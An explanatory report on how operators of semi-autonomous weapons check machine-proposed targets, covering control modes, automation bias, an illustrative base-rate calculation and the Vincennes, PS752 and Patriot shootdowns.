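# Human control interfaces for semi-autonomous weapons that select targets

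## What the operator is asked to check, and why it is hard

A semi-autonomous weapon finds, tracks or labels possible targets, and a human operator chooses which of them to attack. The operator works through a human-machine interface, which consists of the displays, controls and alerts used to monitor and direct the system. Air-defence batteries, warships' guns and missiles, attack drones and armed turrets can all work this way, and some can also be set to fire by themselves.

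Weapons of this kind have been in use for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. In the legal study *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) notes that such systems have so far mostly faced missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Machine learning is changing that, because software can now pick out vehicles and other objects in much busier scenes. In those scenes the sensors also detect clutter, meaning civilians, friendly forces and harmless objects among the possible targets.

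Decision-support software recommends targets or actions but does not itself apply force. One example is Project Maven, a US military programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite images. Lawyers generally treat such software differently from a weapon, though the analyst who accepts or rejects its output has much the same job as the operator of a gun.

Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over these systems, meaning that a person should have enough information, time and power to make a real decision about an attack. Nobody has settled exactly what this requires, but any version needs an operator who can tell when the machine is wrong. The operator's ability to do so depends on the screen, the operating mode, the time available and the surroundings.

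### From detection to firing

NATO staffs, as Sari describes their doctrine, choose targets in two ways. For a known target, analysts build a file, other staff test the intelligence in it, lawyers and commanders review it, and the target goes onto a list, sometimes weeks before anyone attacks it. For a target that appears unexpectedly, staffs use a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. An unknown aircraft flying towards a warship calls for the compressed sequence. Suppose the ship carries something like the US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System, which the naval training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)* describes.

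The ship's radar picks up echoes from waves, birds, rain and aircraft. Software drops the echoes that are too faint or that do not move as an aircraft would, and turns the rest into tracks. A track is a moving object that sensors are following, shown to the operator as a symbol with data such as course, speed and height. An attentive operator can correct many errors in the tracks. For example, two tracks may have swapped labels as they crossed, or one may be jumping about in a way no aircraft could, and the operator can check them with another sensor. The operator cannot check the objects that the software dropped, because the display does not mark where they were.

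The next step is target identification, which means deciding what the object is. The Ship Self-Defense System combines radar detections with data from receivers that pick up other craft's electronic emissions and from identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly or civilian aircraft answer with a code. The software builds one composite track from these inputs and ranks the threats. On a typical display, the shape or colour of the object's symbol then marks it as friendly, unknown or hostile.

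The merging saves work, but it can hide why an aircraft is marked hostile. The hostile symbol may be based on the emissions of a known type of attack aircraft, or on little more than an unanswered IFF query, which a broken transponder would also produce. Unless the display lists the evidence, the two cases look the same. The operator can still call the aircraft by radio, check the civil flight schedule, watch how the aircraft's altitude changes, or ask another ship what its sensors show.

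There is also some confusion about what a person confirms when confirming an identification. Sari went through the record of the UN talks on autonomous weapons and found at least five uses of the word. Delegates have used it for:

- detecting that something is there at all;
- recognising the one object that the operator meant to attack;
- matching an object to a target profile, the stored set of sensor features that a system treats as marking a target;
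- drawing up that profile before the weapon is switched on;
- judging in law that the object is a military objective.

Machines can do the matching, but an operator who accepts a match may well believe that it also settles the legal question, which it may not. Sari cites the scholar Merel Ekelhof's point that a formal identification can sometimes rest on a single intelligence source that does not indicate whether the object is a lawful target.

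Once the objects are labelled, a person or the software has to choose which one to attack, a step called target selection. On the ship, the software ranks the tracks and the display lists the most urgent first. The operator can reorder the list or remove a track, but it is harder to notice that the real threat is missing. Sari observes that selection in the ordinary sense requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart and a decision between them. When the display highlights one track for a yes-or-no answer, the system has already done most of this, and the operator only accepts or refuses that track.

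The next step is approval, when the ship's display recommends engagement and a person consents or holds back. The person can still correct any earlier mistake, but has less time to do so than at any previous step. NATO doctrine puts a last "positive identification" at this point, just before the attack. This step matters a great deal for a target from a list, because the headquarters approved a file, and someone must now establish that the building or truck in view is the one in the file and is still a military objective. On the warship there is no file, and the same few people in one room find the target, make the legal judgement and approve the attack within one short window.

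After the weapon fires, the screen may show its flight and the time to impact, but whether the operator can still correct a mistake depends on the weapon. The operator cannot recall a gun's rounds but can abort some missiles and drones in flight. Others use a seeker that locks on to an object only after launch. No person checks that this object is the intended target, so the operator relies on having sent the weapon to a place where only that target should be.

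*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes what the operator needs in terms of situation awareness, a standard model from human-factors research. The model has three levels: perceiving the elements in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. A track showing an aircraft's height and speed helps with the first level. The decision to fire requires all three, and an operator can read every number on the display correctly and still misjudge where the aircraft is going, or why.

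### Three classes of weapon and one uncertain boundary

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a Department of Defense directive, sets the governing US definitions and distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to engage, once activated, only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may do almost everything else, including acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting the operator to them, prioritizing the selected ones, timing the shot and guiding the munition to the target. Munitions that lock on after launch also count if the crew's procedures maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only what the operator selected.

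The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the Department had dropped the word "human" before "operator" from the 2012 version, but that the new text elsewhere defines an operator as a person. The change seems to make no practical difference.

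An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed to let operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

The definitions classify a weapon as autonomous by what it can do, but as semi-autonomous by what its makers intend. The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, does not fit neatly into either category. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the drone can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it as having a supervising operator. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision on each target. The classification then depends on software settings and standing orders, which a commander can change faster than an engineer can change the airframe.

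The phrase "specific target group" creates a larger uncertainty. The Department of Defense defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as a certain model of tank. The definition is clear enough in extreme cases. An operator who marks four tanks on a screen has selected a specific group. The crew of an Israeli Harpy selects only a category, hostile radars, and may not know that any particular radar is there. The crew sends the weapon to circle over an area, where it detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures and dives on a match.

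Just Security describes a borderline case. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The operator selected a group that no longer exists as a formation, so the drones would have to determine whether each vehicle had been part of it. The definition does not limit how far apart the members may drift or how old the sighting may be.

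The draft text under discussion at the UN in June 2026, which Sari quotes, has the same weakness, because it excludes from its description of autonomous weapons any system for which the attackers determine "the specific target or group of targets". An operator who selects a group approves it once, early, perhaps from an aerial photograph, and the weapon then identifies the individual vehicles without showing them to anyone. The weapon may still count as semi-autonomous, so that label does not indicate what the operator saw.

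### What silence means in each mode

A weapon's class does not determine how the machine prompts the operator for a decision, or whether it does so at all. Engineers distinguish three arrangements, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing.

In approval mode, which human-factors researchers call management by consent, the weapon fires only after a person consents to the particular attack. If the operator is busy or the radio link fails, the weapon does not fire, so the target is missed and the operator's own side may be hit as a result.

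In veto mode, also called management by exception, the weapon fires unless a person stops it in time. The system treats silence as agreement, so it cannot distinguish an operator who studied the track and agreed from one who was still reading or was looking at another track. How well the operator can check a target depends on the length of the veto window. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that crews of the Patriot, a US air-defence missile, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution during the war in Iraq.

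In automatic mode, the operator does not approve or veto individual attacks. A person sets the conditions and switches the mode on, and the machine then engages whatever meets them. After that, the only remaining human control is to turn the machine off. Nothing can be inferred from the operator's silence, because no response was expected. Veto mode becomes more like automatic mode as the time allowed for a veto shrinks, and if that time runs out before a person can read the display, the two are effectively the same.

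A weapon in approval mode is semi-autonomous. In veto or automatic mode, it is autonomous under the American definition, and operator-supervised if the override works. Many systems offer more than one mode. The Ship Self-Defense System, for example, either shows its recommendation to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons itself, so switching modes changes its class.

Navies use the automatic setting because waiting for human approval would take too long. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their systems, describes close-in guns as a last line of protection against threats seconds from impact, with responses faster than human reaction. This is a strong reason to automate fire against a missile skimming over open water, but a much weaker one for a parked vehicle in a town, where the attacker usually has more than a few seconds and the vehicle may belong to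 anybody.

Approval mode forces a human act before each attack, but the operator may still approve an action without noticing that something is wrong with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied this problem in a cockpit. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while answering instructions from air traffic control. In each descent, either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots could refuse what the machine proposed. Although they were trained, knew the aircraft and were not under fire, they often missed the conflict and let the action through, particularly under time pressure. They did worst when the conflict lay in how the automation carried out an instruction, which is the part least visible to a pilot.

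### Trusting too much and trusting too little

The failure to object is called automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong direction from the machine, such as firing at an airliner that the display labels hostile. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine raised no alert, such as overlooking an incoming missile that the software never flagged. Veto mode blurs this distinction slightly, because an operator can go along with a wrong recommendation by doing nothing, and people can die as a result.

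Cummings attributes these errors to a habit of disregarding contrary information, or not looking for it, once a computer has offered a solution. She cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people watched a set of gauges while also doing a tracking task. Thirty-nine of the 40 participants followed incorrect automated advice, although other indications they could have checked contradicted it. This was a simple laboratory task, so trained crews would not necessarily err at the same rate. In a later flight-simulation study by the same group, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both kinds.

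More reliable automation does not make supervision easier, and may make it harder. Puscas describes what researchers call the automation conundrum: the more reliable the automation, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. Part of the cause is that nobody can concentrate for hours on a display where nothing happens. When something does happen, the operator has to work out the situation from scratch. Puscas reports suggestions for keeping operators engaged, such as having them search for defined objects or prompting them to check the system's status. One expert she interviewed thought the real answer was to give operators meaningful tasks.

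Operators can also cause harm by distrusting a machine. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output even when it is right, or more reliable than the person's own judgement. An operator who has seen a dozen false alarms may dismiss the next alarm even though it is real. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system in which a bias against the automation caused the harm. Puscas treats over-trust and under-trust as failures of calibration, meaning that a person's trust does not match what the machine can do. Calibration is difficult because what the machine can do changes with its surroundings, by an amount that can be calculated.

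### A calculation with invented numbers

This example uses invented figures and assumes, for simplicity, that every military vehicle is a lawful target and no civilian vehicle is. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 vehicles in a busy district, and 10 of them are military. The base rate, which is the share of observed objects that are lawful targets, is then 1%. If the detector flags 90% of the military vehicles and 2% of the civilian ones, it flags 9 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones, so only about 31% of its flags are correct.

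At a front where 500 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the same detector, with the same error rates, would flag 450 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so one flag in 46 would be wrong. An operator who learned the work there would reasonably come to trust the flags, but that trust would be dangerous in the busy district, where more than two flags in three are false.

Suppose a reviewer now checks each flag in the busy district before anyone fires, and keeps 95% of the true flags. The share of false flags the reviewer rejects depends on the evidence available. With separate evidence, such as a sensor of another type or an observer on the ground, the reviewer might reject 80% of them. A reviewer who sees only the image that the machine saw might reject 20%.

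| Invented case | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front, flags from the detector alone | 450 | 10 | 98% |
| Busy district, flags from the detector alone | 9 | 19.8 | 31% |
| Busy district, approved by a reviewer with separate evidence | 8.6 | 4.0 | 68% |
| Busy district, approved by a reviewer with the same image | 8.6 | 15.8 | 35% |

Before the detector flags anything, the odds that a vehicle in the district is military are 10 to 990. The detector flags 90% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 45. That makes them 450 to 990, or a 31% chance that the vehicle is military. A reviewer with separate evidence approves 95% of flagged military vehicles and 20% of flagged civilian ones, so approval multiplies the odds by another 4.75. If the reviewer sees only the image the detector used, the approval rates are 95%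 and 80%, and approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

The rejection rate in the second case is low mainly because the civilian vehicles that were falsely flagged are the ones that looked military in that image, at that angle and in that light, so they tend to look military to a person too. Laziness has little to do with it. A human reviewer has some knowledge that the detector lacks, such as what a farm truck would be doing on that road at harvest time, which is why the figure is 20% and not zero. A second reviewer looking at the same picture would add less than the first did.

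A high rejection rate is not evidence of careful checking, because an operator who distrusts the machine can be no more accurate in approving targets than one who trusts it completely. In the formula, approving every flag multiplies the odds by one, and so does rejecting half the flags at random. Either way, 31% of the approved targets are correct, but random rejection also loses half of the real targets.

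To raise the share of correct approvals in the busy district to 90%, the reviewer would have to reject about 95% of the false flags while keeping 95% of the true ones. To reach the same share without a reviewer, the detector would have to flag only about one civilian vehicle in a thousand instead of one in fifty. Real detectors' error rates also vary from place to place, and are generally worse in surroundings unlike those of their tests. Whatever the exact figures, a human check is only as useful as the independent information the reviewer has. An approval button under the detector's own picture provides almost no such information, but a radio call that the driver answers might be enough to show whether the flag is correct.

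## Two airliners shot down: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Tehran in 2020

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. In January 2020 an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing 176. In both cases a person decided to fire, and someone on the same side had information suggesting that the aircraft was an airliner. The Vincennes crew had much of this information on their own consoles. Near Tehran, the launcher's display gave the wrong direction for the aircraft, and the flight data were at a military centre that the crew may never have heard from.

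### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system whose radar and computers track aircraft and control the ship's missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry. His team recovered the ship's data tapes, so the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the Aegis readings with the crew's testimony.

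The crew had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi jet had attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then gave its captains more latitude to use force, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air-defence systems. Intelligence officers had warned of an unusual attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and military aircraft shared. At 06:43 GMT on 3 July the Vincennes opened fire on a group of Iranian gunboats after one of them shot at its helicopter. Four minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

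| Time (GMT) | Aegis data | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet, civilian IFF code 6760 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, 334 knots, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that an F-14 is closing; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
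| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire and orders a fire-control radar onto the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, 371 knots | An operator begins calling out updates, and soon reports a descent |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,400 feet, 380 knots, climbing | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet, 383 knots | The first missile hits |

The airliner never descended before the missile hit it. It stayed inside its airway and sent the same civilian code from take-off onwards.

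Captain Will Rogers first heard of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, estimated that Rogers really had a minute or less to decide, because he was mostly attending to the boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so an officer turned the ship hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. The turn threw books and equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew worked.

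The correct altitude was available in that room throughout. Crew members radioed warnings to the aircraft that gave its height as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, all of which matched the Aegis data. Other operators a few steps away remembered the aircraft starting to descend while the last of these warnings were going out.

### What each display showed

The captain and his senior officers sat before four large screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed a flat map with a symbol for every track, and operators could add a short text label to a symbol. At 06:50 an operator labeled this track "F-14". The large screens could not show altitude in real time.

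Altitude appeared instead on a small read-out at each console, as a number for the track the operator had selected. The investigators' list of what the read-out showed includes course, speed and altitude but no sign for climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember one altitude and compare it with the next to tell which way an aircraft was going. Rogers did not normally use his read-out and relied on his operators, who he thought were better trained to read it. He kept his own screen and selected track on the boats.

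A separate panel, the remote control indicator, displayed IFF replies. Airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while Mode II is military. The main Aegis computer always attached an IFF reply to a particular track, but the panel did not, so an operator checking one aircraft could see a reply from another.

The senior air-defence officer's screen also showed the airway, but only as a single line drawn slightly west of the true centre. The real airway was 20 miles wide. Flight 655 was well within it, a little over three miles off the centreline, but Rogers treated that distance as evidence that it was not an airliner, because the airliners he had seen before had kept to the middle.

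The weapons consoles interrupted the crew, but the interruptions did not help, and none concerned what the aircraft was. The officer at the air-defence console pressed the wrong buttons several times, and each time the message "select weapon" came up. Another operator requested a guidance radar more than twenty times before the authorisation went through.

### Three suspected interface faults

The false report of a descent has received the most attention. From the time the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported on the internal voice circuit that it was descending and speeding up. Three others on watch agreed with him, though Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they had all reached that view independently. Another operator recalled hearing that the aircraft had dropped 5,000 or 6,000 feet, but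 his own console did not show altitude.

Fogarty could not establish the cause. He suggested that the coordinator had called out ranges, which were falling, and that others took them for altitudes, or that he had confused the two numbers on his read-out. Navy medical staff proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening unconsciously distorts new data to fit. The crew's memories do little to help decide between these explanations. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through about half a minute after the missile struck, as it fell into the sea. The mistake also reached the public through Crowe's first account, which described an aircraft diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared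 that account with Fogarty's findings.

Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report decided the outcome, given how little time was left. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and Crowe asked that they also show the word "ascending" or "descending". The Navy later spent years on display research prompted by the case. A trend marker would have let everyone else see at a glance that the coordinator was wrong and contradict him, though it might not have corrected the coordinator himself, who already had the right altitude in front of him.

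The IFF error is easier to trace. The indicator accepted replies only from a set distance, called the range gate, and the operator had to move the gate by hand. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airport. A military aircraft on the ground there could therefore have answered, and its reply would have appeared while the supervisor was watching the airliner. This was possible because atmospheric conditions that morning were carrying signals unusually far.

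The code was Mode II 1100, which the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. It appeared only briefly and was never in the main Aegis data. The coordinator interrogated the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply, but the F-14 label stayed. Crowe did not consider the IFF mistake critical, because an attacker could send a civilian code or none at all, as Iranian fighters had done in April. Fogarty still asked the Navy to look into a gate that would follow the selected track automatically.

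The evidence about the track number is weaker. The aircraft was first labelled track 4474 on the Vincennes and 4131 on the frigate USS Sides, which was sharing data over a radio link. The ships' systems matched the two tracks and kept 4131. Bode and Watts, drawing on later analysts, write that 4474 was then reassigned to a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft landing on a carrier, and that Rogers did not know of the change. On this theory, someone on the Vincennes called up 4474 and read out the altitude of the descending A-6 instead of the airliner's.

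Fogarty concluded that no track crossover had occurred, meaning that two aircraft never shared one number at the same time. The theory could still be right, because it requires only that someone used an out-of-date number. According to his own timeline, a British warship transmitted 4474 at 06:51 as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one Vincennes operator selected it for five seconds at 06:52. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, when it was really about 380, which is some evidence that they had read the strike aircraft's speed instead.

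However, the other aircraft was at 11,900 feet, not near 7,800, when the operator selected it. The Vincennes system also dropped the number 40 seconds later, before or just as the steady reports of a descent began. The tapes did not preserve what the captain and his two senior officers selected on their consoles, so the theory is possible but unproven.

### Whether Aegis had identified an airliner

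*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the Vincennes case as an example of algorithm aversion. It says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification.

The US Department of Defense investigation does not support that description. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of an aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew themselves labelled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" and then "F-14". The display did not recommend holding fire, so the crew had no such recommendation to reject.

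Aegis's measurements were correct, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. In that sense the crew disregarded the system, but apparently not because they distrusted it. The senior air-defence officer, who could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He knew the operators and considered them reliable. But the crew too readily accepted the military IFF code, which came from the ship's equipment, and that looks more like automation bias. Bode and Watts note that some analysts attribute the whole incident to too little trust in the machine, an explanation they find too simple.

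Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him to talk to headquarters about both the air and the surface fight. A less experienced officer took over the main air-defence console. Crist concluded that this had in effect denied Rogers a second check on what the console operators reported.

The crew of the Sides, which did not have Aegis, were also watching the aircraft. Their captain decided that it was no threat because of its path relative to his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and past experience. Later accounts sometimes present this as a correct identification, but all of his reasons could have applied to a real F-14. Two of his crew read a civilian code and concluded that the aircraft was the regular Iranian passenger flight. They said they told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not recall hearing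 it.

### Evidence that an airliner would also produce

Rogers and his officers gave many reasons for treating the aircraft as hostile, but most would have been equally true of an airliner. It had taken off from an airport that both fighters and airliners used. It was flying straight at the ship, but the Vincennes had manoeuvred to within a mile of the airway's centreline, so any airliner on that route would have come towards it. Its speed was normal for either type, since the investigators noted that an Airbus normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots and that Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400.

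The aircraft also did not answer repeated radio calls. The ship sent its warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian one because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers. The warnings gave a position or a course and speed but did not make clear which aircraft they meant. Responding to a warning could also be dangerous. A month earlier, a British Airways pilot landing at Dubai had acknowledged a challenge from the USS Halyburton, turned as instructed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft.

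As in the earlier calculation, evidence that fits an airliner and a fighter equally well does not change the odds, however much of it there is. Two items on the list, the military IFF code and the descent towards the ship, could have helped distinguish between the two, but both were false.

The crew's experience may also have misled them about how common airliners were. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. Yet more than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Gulf. Ships rarely challenged them because most were high up and easy to recognise. An airliner climbing out of an Iranian airport looked more like the aircraft that ships did challenge.

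Standing orders also made it harder to clear an aircraft. One required crews to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and Crist later ordered a correction to it. Another warned that a suicide attack would most likely come from a craft that behaved normally until the last moment, so a crew that took this literally could not find normal behaviour reassuring. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label the captain would have had to treat the unknown aircraft the same way, and he may be right. If so, a better display alone would not have saved the flight, because no reading would have proved to the crew that the aircraft was harmless.

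### A misaligned launcher near Tehran

PS752, a Boeing 737, left Tehran's main airport on the morning of 8 January 2020. A few hours earlier, Iran had attacked bases housing American troops in Iraq in response to the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani, and its air defences were on high alert for a counter-strike. World of Aviation reported that Iran raised the alert level at about 4 a.m., after which civil flights needed the military's permission to depart. The military authorised PS752's departure at 6:10. About five minutes into the flight, a unit of the Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at the plane.

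The unit was a Tor-M1, a mobile short-range system that has its own radar and can shoot at cruise missiles as well as aircraft. Bode and Watts describe a manual mode and an automatic one, in which the system targets everything its IFF does not recognise as friendly. Iranian officials said the operator tried to get permission and then fired, which suggests he was not using the automatic mode.

Someone had moved the launcher shortly before and had not realigned its direction system. Iran's preliminary report put the resulting error at 107 degrees, according to AINonline's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020), and the final report, from March 2021, put it at 105. The aircraft was coming from the airport, to the southeast. According to *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by the Canadian government's Forensic Team, it would have seemed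 on the launcher's display to come from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. Southeast is a bearing of 135 degrees, and adding 105 gives 240, which is roughly southwest.

A misalignment of this kind rotates the whole picture, but the aircraft's distance, speed, altitude and rate of climb should still have been right. Bode and Watts cite a commentator who thought the operator should have identified the aircraft from its speed, its altitude and the civilian flight corridor. That is fair for speed and altitude, but the corridor would not have helped, because the display was 105 degrees out and showed the aircraft outside it.

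The operator was supposed to ask his superiors before firing. According to The National's *Iran says misaligned radar led to Ukrainian jet downing*, the preliminary report found that the crew could not reach their command centre and fired twice without approval. A Revolutionary Guards commander attributed the communication failure to jamming or heavy network traffic. He also said that headquarters had warned the unit several times of incoming cruise missiles, and that the operator mistook the airliner for one.

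The unit was supposed to operate in approval mode, so the broken link should have prevented a launch. But the launcher could evidently fire without approval, so the safeguard depended on the operator's willingness to follow a rule while he believed a missile was coming at him. According to the same commander, the operator had about ten seconds to decide. The commander is an interested party, but his figure is not implausible for a short-range system. Bode and Watts cite a reaction time as short as eight seconds from identification to launch.

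### Where the Iranian and Canadian accounts differ

Both inquiries accept that a misaligned unit would have shown the airliner in the wrong place, but they differ on how much of the shootdown the misalignment explains. According to the Forensic Team's summary, Iran's final report attributed the misalignment to human error and the shootdown to "unanticipated errors in threat identification" by the missile unit. The preliminary report had described a chain of failures in which avoiding any one would have saved the aircraft.

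The Canadian Forensic Team doubted that the error could have gone unnoticed for so long. It thought it likely that the operator either failed to align the system or failed to detect the fault in the six hours after the unit deployed. Other flights had left the same airport that morning, and a misaligned display would have put those in the wrong place too. The team points out that, under Iran's stated procedures, the crew had very likely spoken to their command several times while identifying these earlier flights. Each conversation was a chance to notice that the launcher's bearings did not match the known departures. The team thought that an error of 105 degrees should have been obvious to the unit's immediate superiors.

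They also asked how the misalignment arose. If moving the launcher caused it, either the crew broke the Guards' procedures or the procedures were inadequate. Iran did not provide enough information to tell which.

The largest difference concerns the chain of command. The Forensic Team complained that Iran's final report omitted military actions other than the operator's, as well as the quality of his training and supervision. Iran also did not say what steps, if any, he took to find out whether the aircraft was civilian. According to the Forensic Team's *Command and Control Failures*, Iran acknowledged that a civil and military coordination centre had civilian radar data and the flight information for PS752, but did not show whether anyone passed these to the missile unit.

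The operator's share of the blame depends on whether the centre sent the information. If it did and he ignored it, the failure was mostly his. If it sent nothing, the military had cleared the flight for take-off and left the crew to identify it themselves in a few seconds. The Canadian criticisms are persuasive about what Iran ought to explain, but they do not establish which of these happened.

### What each crew could have checked

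| Possible check | USS Vincennes | Tor-M1 near Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| Height and climb | Correct on the consoles, but senior officers relied on spoken reports | Should have been correct; Iran has not said whether the operator considered them |
| Direction of flight | Correct, but consistent with an airliner or an attack | Wrong by 105 degrees |
| Transponder | Correct civilian code in Aegis, with a false military code on a separate panel | No published account of what the operator saw |
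| Flight information | A printed timetable, which the late departure did not match | Held at the coordination centre; nobody has shown that it reached the unit |
| A second observer | USS Sides, where two men recognised the flight | The command centre, which the crew could not reach |

The quickest way for the Vincennes crew to check whether the aircraft was descending was to read its altitude twice, a few seconds apart. Crist pointed out that the senior air-defence officer could have done this at the console directly in front of him. A second interrogation with the range gate in the right place would have tested the IFF reading, and the coordinator's repeat attempt came back without the military code. The two checks would have removed the only two pieces of evidence that clearly favoured an F-14, though neither would have proved that the aircraft was an airliner.

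Proof that the aircraft was an airliner was harder to get. Crew members consulted the timetable, and the identification supervisor looked at it when the track first appeared, but it listed Flight 655 for 06:20 and the aircraft took off at 06:47. A call to air traffic control could have settled the question, but American ships in the Gulf had only one radio for the civilian band. They kept it on the distress frequency, and retuning it could take more than an hour. The Sides was already on a shared data link that carried positions and track numbers, but nobody used the ships' voice circuits to pass on what the two men had recognised.

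The Tor-M1 operator had less information to check. Looking again at the direction display would only have repeated the error. He could have noticed that the target was climbing, which would be odd for a cruise missile on its way to Tehran, or compared its apparent direction with a landmark or a known departure. Checking the direction was much more practical in the hours before the emergency than in the last ten seconds. A routine comparison with the first airliner to leave that morning could have exposed the fault before he had to decide whether to fire.

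Airliners made identification harder in both places because crews could no longer assume that an aircraft not known to be friendly was probably hostile. Fogarty noted that the Navy had designed its identification tools mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons could often reach further and react faster than its sensors could evaluate a target. He wanted crews to train with simulated airliners flying close to simulated attackers. He also proposed that airliners climb to at least 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because a ship's crew would be unlikely to mistake an aircraft at that height for a threat. In Tehran, the military controlled civil departures that morning and could have stopped them while its missile crews were waiting for an attack.

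## Friendly aircraft shot down: Patriot batteries in 2003 and USS Gettysburg in 2024

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. In both cases the Patriot software falsely reported an incoming missile, and the crews had little practice in questioning its reports. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea, this time after the ship's captain decided to fire.

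### How Patriot classifies a track

A Patriot battery's radar tracks an object, and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, ballistic missile, cruise missile or anti-radiation missile. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, so they threaten the battery itself. According to Bode and Watts, the software takes into account how the object flies, where it came from and whether it is following the airspace rules. A missing IFF reply also counts towards a hostile label. Two operators in a van see the result as a symbol on a screen.

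Engineers have to define the categories fairly loosely, or the software will overlook a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or arrives from an odd angle. But if the definition of a missile is too broad, some friendly aircraft will fit it.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode is an approval mode. Its automatic mode is a veto mode, because an operator can stop a launch. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

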